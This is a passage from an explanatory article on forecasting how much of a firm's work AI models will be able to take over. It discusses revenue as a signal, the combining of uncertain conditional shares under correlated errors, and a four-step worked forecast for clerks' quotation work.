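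Revenue can also overstate usefulness. Another reader trusts this measure least, arguing that much of the AI revenue in 2026 came from company pilots and from computing commitments that suppliers had financed. A pilot brings in money until the firm cancels it, whether or not it works. Investment in data centres can also raise revenue, because a developer with more computing power available for customers can sell more of the same model. To estimate usable capability from revenue, a forecaster would need to adjust for prices and find out how much of the money pays for routine use.

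Kokotajlo was struck that his forecasts from time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs for all three and they share a model of how computing and software improve. The forecasters acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices.

All of these dates are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, without pauses like OpenAI's in 2026. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, also thought the model's output was too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

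### Combining uncertain shares

A forecaster can build a range for the usable share from the chain of conditional shares. Suppose a model will be able to do 60% of a firm's tasks, its work will be reliable and acceptable on 50% of those, and 40% of those will be worth the cost. The median estimate of the usable share is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%.

If each share is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way, the first could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. When the errors are independent, a high value for one share will often offset a low value for another, so the combined uncertainty is a factor of 1.5^√3, or about 2, and the range is 6% to 24%. When all three errors move together, the factor is 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the range is 4% to 41%.

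For a correlation of r between each pair of errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 1.5^√(3 + 6r):

| Correlation between errors | Combined factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6% to 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 4% to 32% |
| 1 | 3.4 | 4% to 41% |

Multiplying the three low values together and the three high values together gives the right range only if the errors move together. If each share's range has an 80% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the combined range of 4% to 41% has a 97% chance of containing the true product, rather than 80%.

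Errors in AI forecasts tend to move together because one surprise affects several shares. A model that is better than expected can do more tasks, fail less often and need fewer attempts, which lowers the cost of a correct result. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they depend on the same underlying capability. A forecaster who applies one growth rate to every share adds another error that affects them all.

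Some errors offset each other, however, because a model often barely manages the tasks that have only just become possible. In the invented office, 60 of the 100 tasks were possible, and 40 of those 60 (67%) were reliable. If a new model makes 15 more tasks possible but none of them reliable, the share of tasks that are possible rises to 75% and the share of possible tasks that are reliable falls to 53%, while the number of reliable tasks stays at 40. Without data on how the shares have moved in the past, a forecaster can reasonably start with a correlation of 0.5 and show the two extreme ranges beside it.

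Expressing a range as a factor doesn't work for shares near 100%, because 1.5 times 80% is more than 100%. Applying the factor to the odds avoids this problem. A share of 80% has odds of 4:1, and halving or doubling those odds gives a range of 67% to 89%.

Forecast ranges usually leave out the uncertainty that comes from changes to the harness or the test. The OSWorld result in the 2025 survey went from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its review. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks, so nobody could resolve the survey's question about it. The problems in LiveCodeBench Pro change over time, and later agents in the Remote Labor Index had more time, tools and money.

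GPT-6 Astra's two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by a factor of 1.6. Adding an independent error of that size widens the range for three independent shares from 6%–24% to 5%–28%. If the new harness also changes reliability and cost, the error isn't independent and the range should be even wider.

### Making the forecast

A forecaster can estimate in four steps how much of a firm's clerks' work on quotations a model will be able to take over.

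**1. Fix what the forecast covers.** Every later estimate has to use the same choices:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Task set | All types of quotation the firm sent in October 2026 |
| Weights | Clerks' hours spent on each type |
| Stage | Supervised pilot |
| Success threshold | A senior clerk would send at least 95% of the model's quotations of that type unchanged |
| Budget | Less per quotation than the clerk's time costs, including checks and corrections |
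| Date | 31 December 2027 |

The forecaster estimates three conditional shares: what share of the hours goes to quotations the model can do, what share of those hours meets the threshold, and what share of the hours that meet it fits the budget. Each estimate needs its own range and a note of the evidence behind it. With the shares from the earlier example and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 12%, with a range of 4% to 32%.

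The third step is to check the product against a direct trend. For example, if earlier pilots, six months apart, found usable shares of 4%, 6% and 9%, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.5 each time. Extending that trend to the forecast date, a year after the last pilot, gives about 19%. This is inside the range but well above 12%, so the forecaster should check whether any share in the product is too low. If none stands out, a median of about 15% would be a fair compromise, especially since participants in the 2022 tournament didn't beat simple trends.

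The fourth step is to write down what would resolve the forecast. The firm could agree to run the best generally available model on a fixed number of new quotations of each type, have two senior clerks judge the results, and weight those results by the hours recorded in October 2026. It should also record which harness will be used and what happens if the model is withdrawn or the firm changes its template. Finally, it should list events that would justify revising the forecast early, such as a large price cut or a new rule on who must sign a quotation.

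When a forecast comes due, the firm should score each share as well as the product, because two errors can cancel out and make a poor forecast look accurate. Over many forecasts, ranges given with 80% confidence should contain the result about 80% of the time. Ten forecasts about the same model are a weaker test than ten about different models, because a single surprise about that model could make them all wrong.
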